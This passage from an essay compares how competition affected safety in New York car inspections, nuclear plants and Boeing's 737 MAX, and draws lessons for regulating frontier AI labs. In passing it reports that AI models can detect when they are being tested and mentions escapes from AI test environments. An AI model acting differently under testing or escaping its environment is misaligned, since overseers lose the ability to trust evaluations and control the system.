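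If the pattern applies to AI, the most worrying labs would be those struggling financially but still close to the frontier. Intense competition could produce more of them. A merger or bankruptcy could remove one, although a failing lab might take its greatest risks just before it closed.

### A minimum that regulators enforce

The inspection results in the table differ strikingly between cars built before and after 2001. Modern cars store a code when they detect a fault, and a mechanic can erase the codes by disconnecting the battery. This also resets several indicators, which become ready again only after the car has been driven for a while. New York let cars from 1996 to 2000 take the test with two indicators not ready, but allowed newer cars only one. The looser rule made it easier to erase a code and test the car before the code reappeared.

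Nearby rivals made garages more lenient with the older cars but had almost no effect on how they treated the newer ones. This may be partly because newer cars have fewer faults to hide. Still, the difference suggests that a small improvement in a test can remove most of the opportunity for competitors to cheat.

Auditing the inspection stations was less effective. New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, some of them undercover. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, yet competition still affected inspection results. AI developers' safety tests have a similar weakness, because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Better audits of developers won't help much if the tests are easy to pass.

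A regulator's demands can also slow companies down. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that American reactors with longer operating licence reviews went on to have fewer reportable safety events, even after allowing for many other differences. Reviews also tended to take longer when state governments were more involved. A longer review might uncover faults or give the builders more time to fix them. Either explanation would give some support to Amodei's proposed waiting period, but the finding is only a correlation, and the plants with longer reviews may have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

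Hausman stresses that her result depends on a strong regulator. Nuclear plant owners have a commercial reason to avoid accidents partly because the regulator can shut an unsafe plant. If the regulator were more lenient, owners in the same competitive market might profit from running reactors that needed repairs.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how competition can weaken a regulator's minimum safety standards. Boeing and Airbus sell nearly all the world's large passenger jets. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its most popular plane. Boeing responded the next year by updating its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Two of the updated planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

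In its September 2020 final report on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US House of Representatives' transportation committee described pressure at Boeing to compete with Airbus's A320neo by keeping costs down and the programme on schedule. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor, and left it out of the pilots' manuals. The company also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for their pilots, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if that training proved necessary.

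The Federal Aviation Administration had the power to refuse approval, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. After the first crash, the agency's analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

Boeing had a valuable business to lose, and it paid heavily when regulators grounded the plane for 20 months in the United States. These incentives didn't prevent the crashes, because a company can respond only to the risks it recognises. A careful AI lab could make the same kind of mistake. The case doesn't show that two competitors are more dangerous than one or ten, though, because the same two companies competed during decades when flying became much safer.

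Frontier AI has much weaker minimum safety requirements than aviation or nuclear power. The US government can intervene in an emergency, as it did with Anthropic's models in June, but no American agency routinely inspects frontier labs or licenses their models. The labs largely decide which tests a model must pass. Evaluators embedded in the labs would let outsiders see more, but someone would also need the authority to act on what the evaluators found.

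AI companies could copy one approach from the nuclear industry before Congress passes a law. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, reactor owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, because a serious accident at any of them could turn the public against them all. AI companies face the same risk. However, AI companies compete for the same customers, while reactor owners mostly did not. Reactor owners also already had a regulator that could close them down if they didn't improve, and AI companies have none.

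### How far the comparison reaches

These studies measure different things. Bennett and colleagues count nearby rivals, Hausman studies a change in ownership and pricing, Keeley studies market power, and Rose studies profits. A finding about one may not apply to the others. For instance, selling a reactor into a competitive market doesn't make its owner race against nearby reactors.

The industries also learn from accidents that society survives. Investigators can recover a crashed plane's flight recorders and order changes to every similar aircraft. Nuclear regulators can study small malfunctions, but Hausman notes that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, so researchers have to assume it rises and falls with the number of smaller incidents. The escapes from AI test environments may be similarly useful warnings, but nobody knows whether preventing more of them would reduce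 the chance of losing control of a far more capable system.

AI companies can escape national regulators more easily than car inspection garages or nuclear plants can. A garage can't inspect New York's cars from another country, and a reactor can't be moved. Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies can generally relocate, so countries may end up competing to offer looser rules.

The largest difference between AI and these industries is how much a company could gain by being first. A lenient garage gains a few customers, and Boeing still sold thousands of planes after Airbus moved first. Some AI developers expect that the first company to automate its own research could pull permanently ahead, which would mean that a cautious company risks losing much more than in any of these industries. Askell and colleagues consider another possibility, that AI companies will keep overtaking one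 another indefinitely. AI would then be more like other industries, and customers, courts and regulators would have more chances to punish a careless company. But Askell and colleagues also mention research suggesting that one company tends to get well ahead of the rest in such races.
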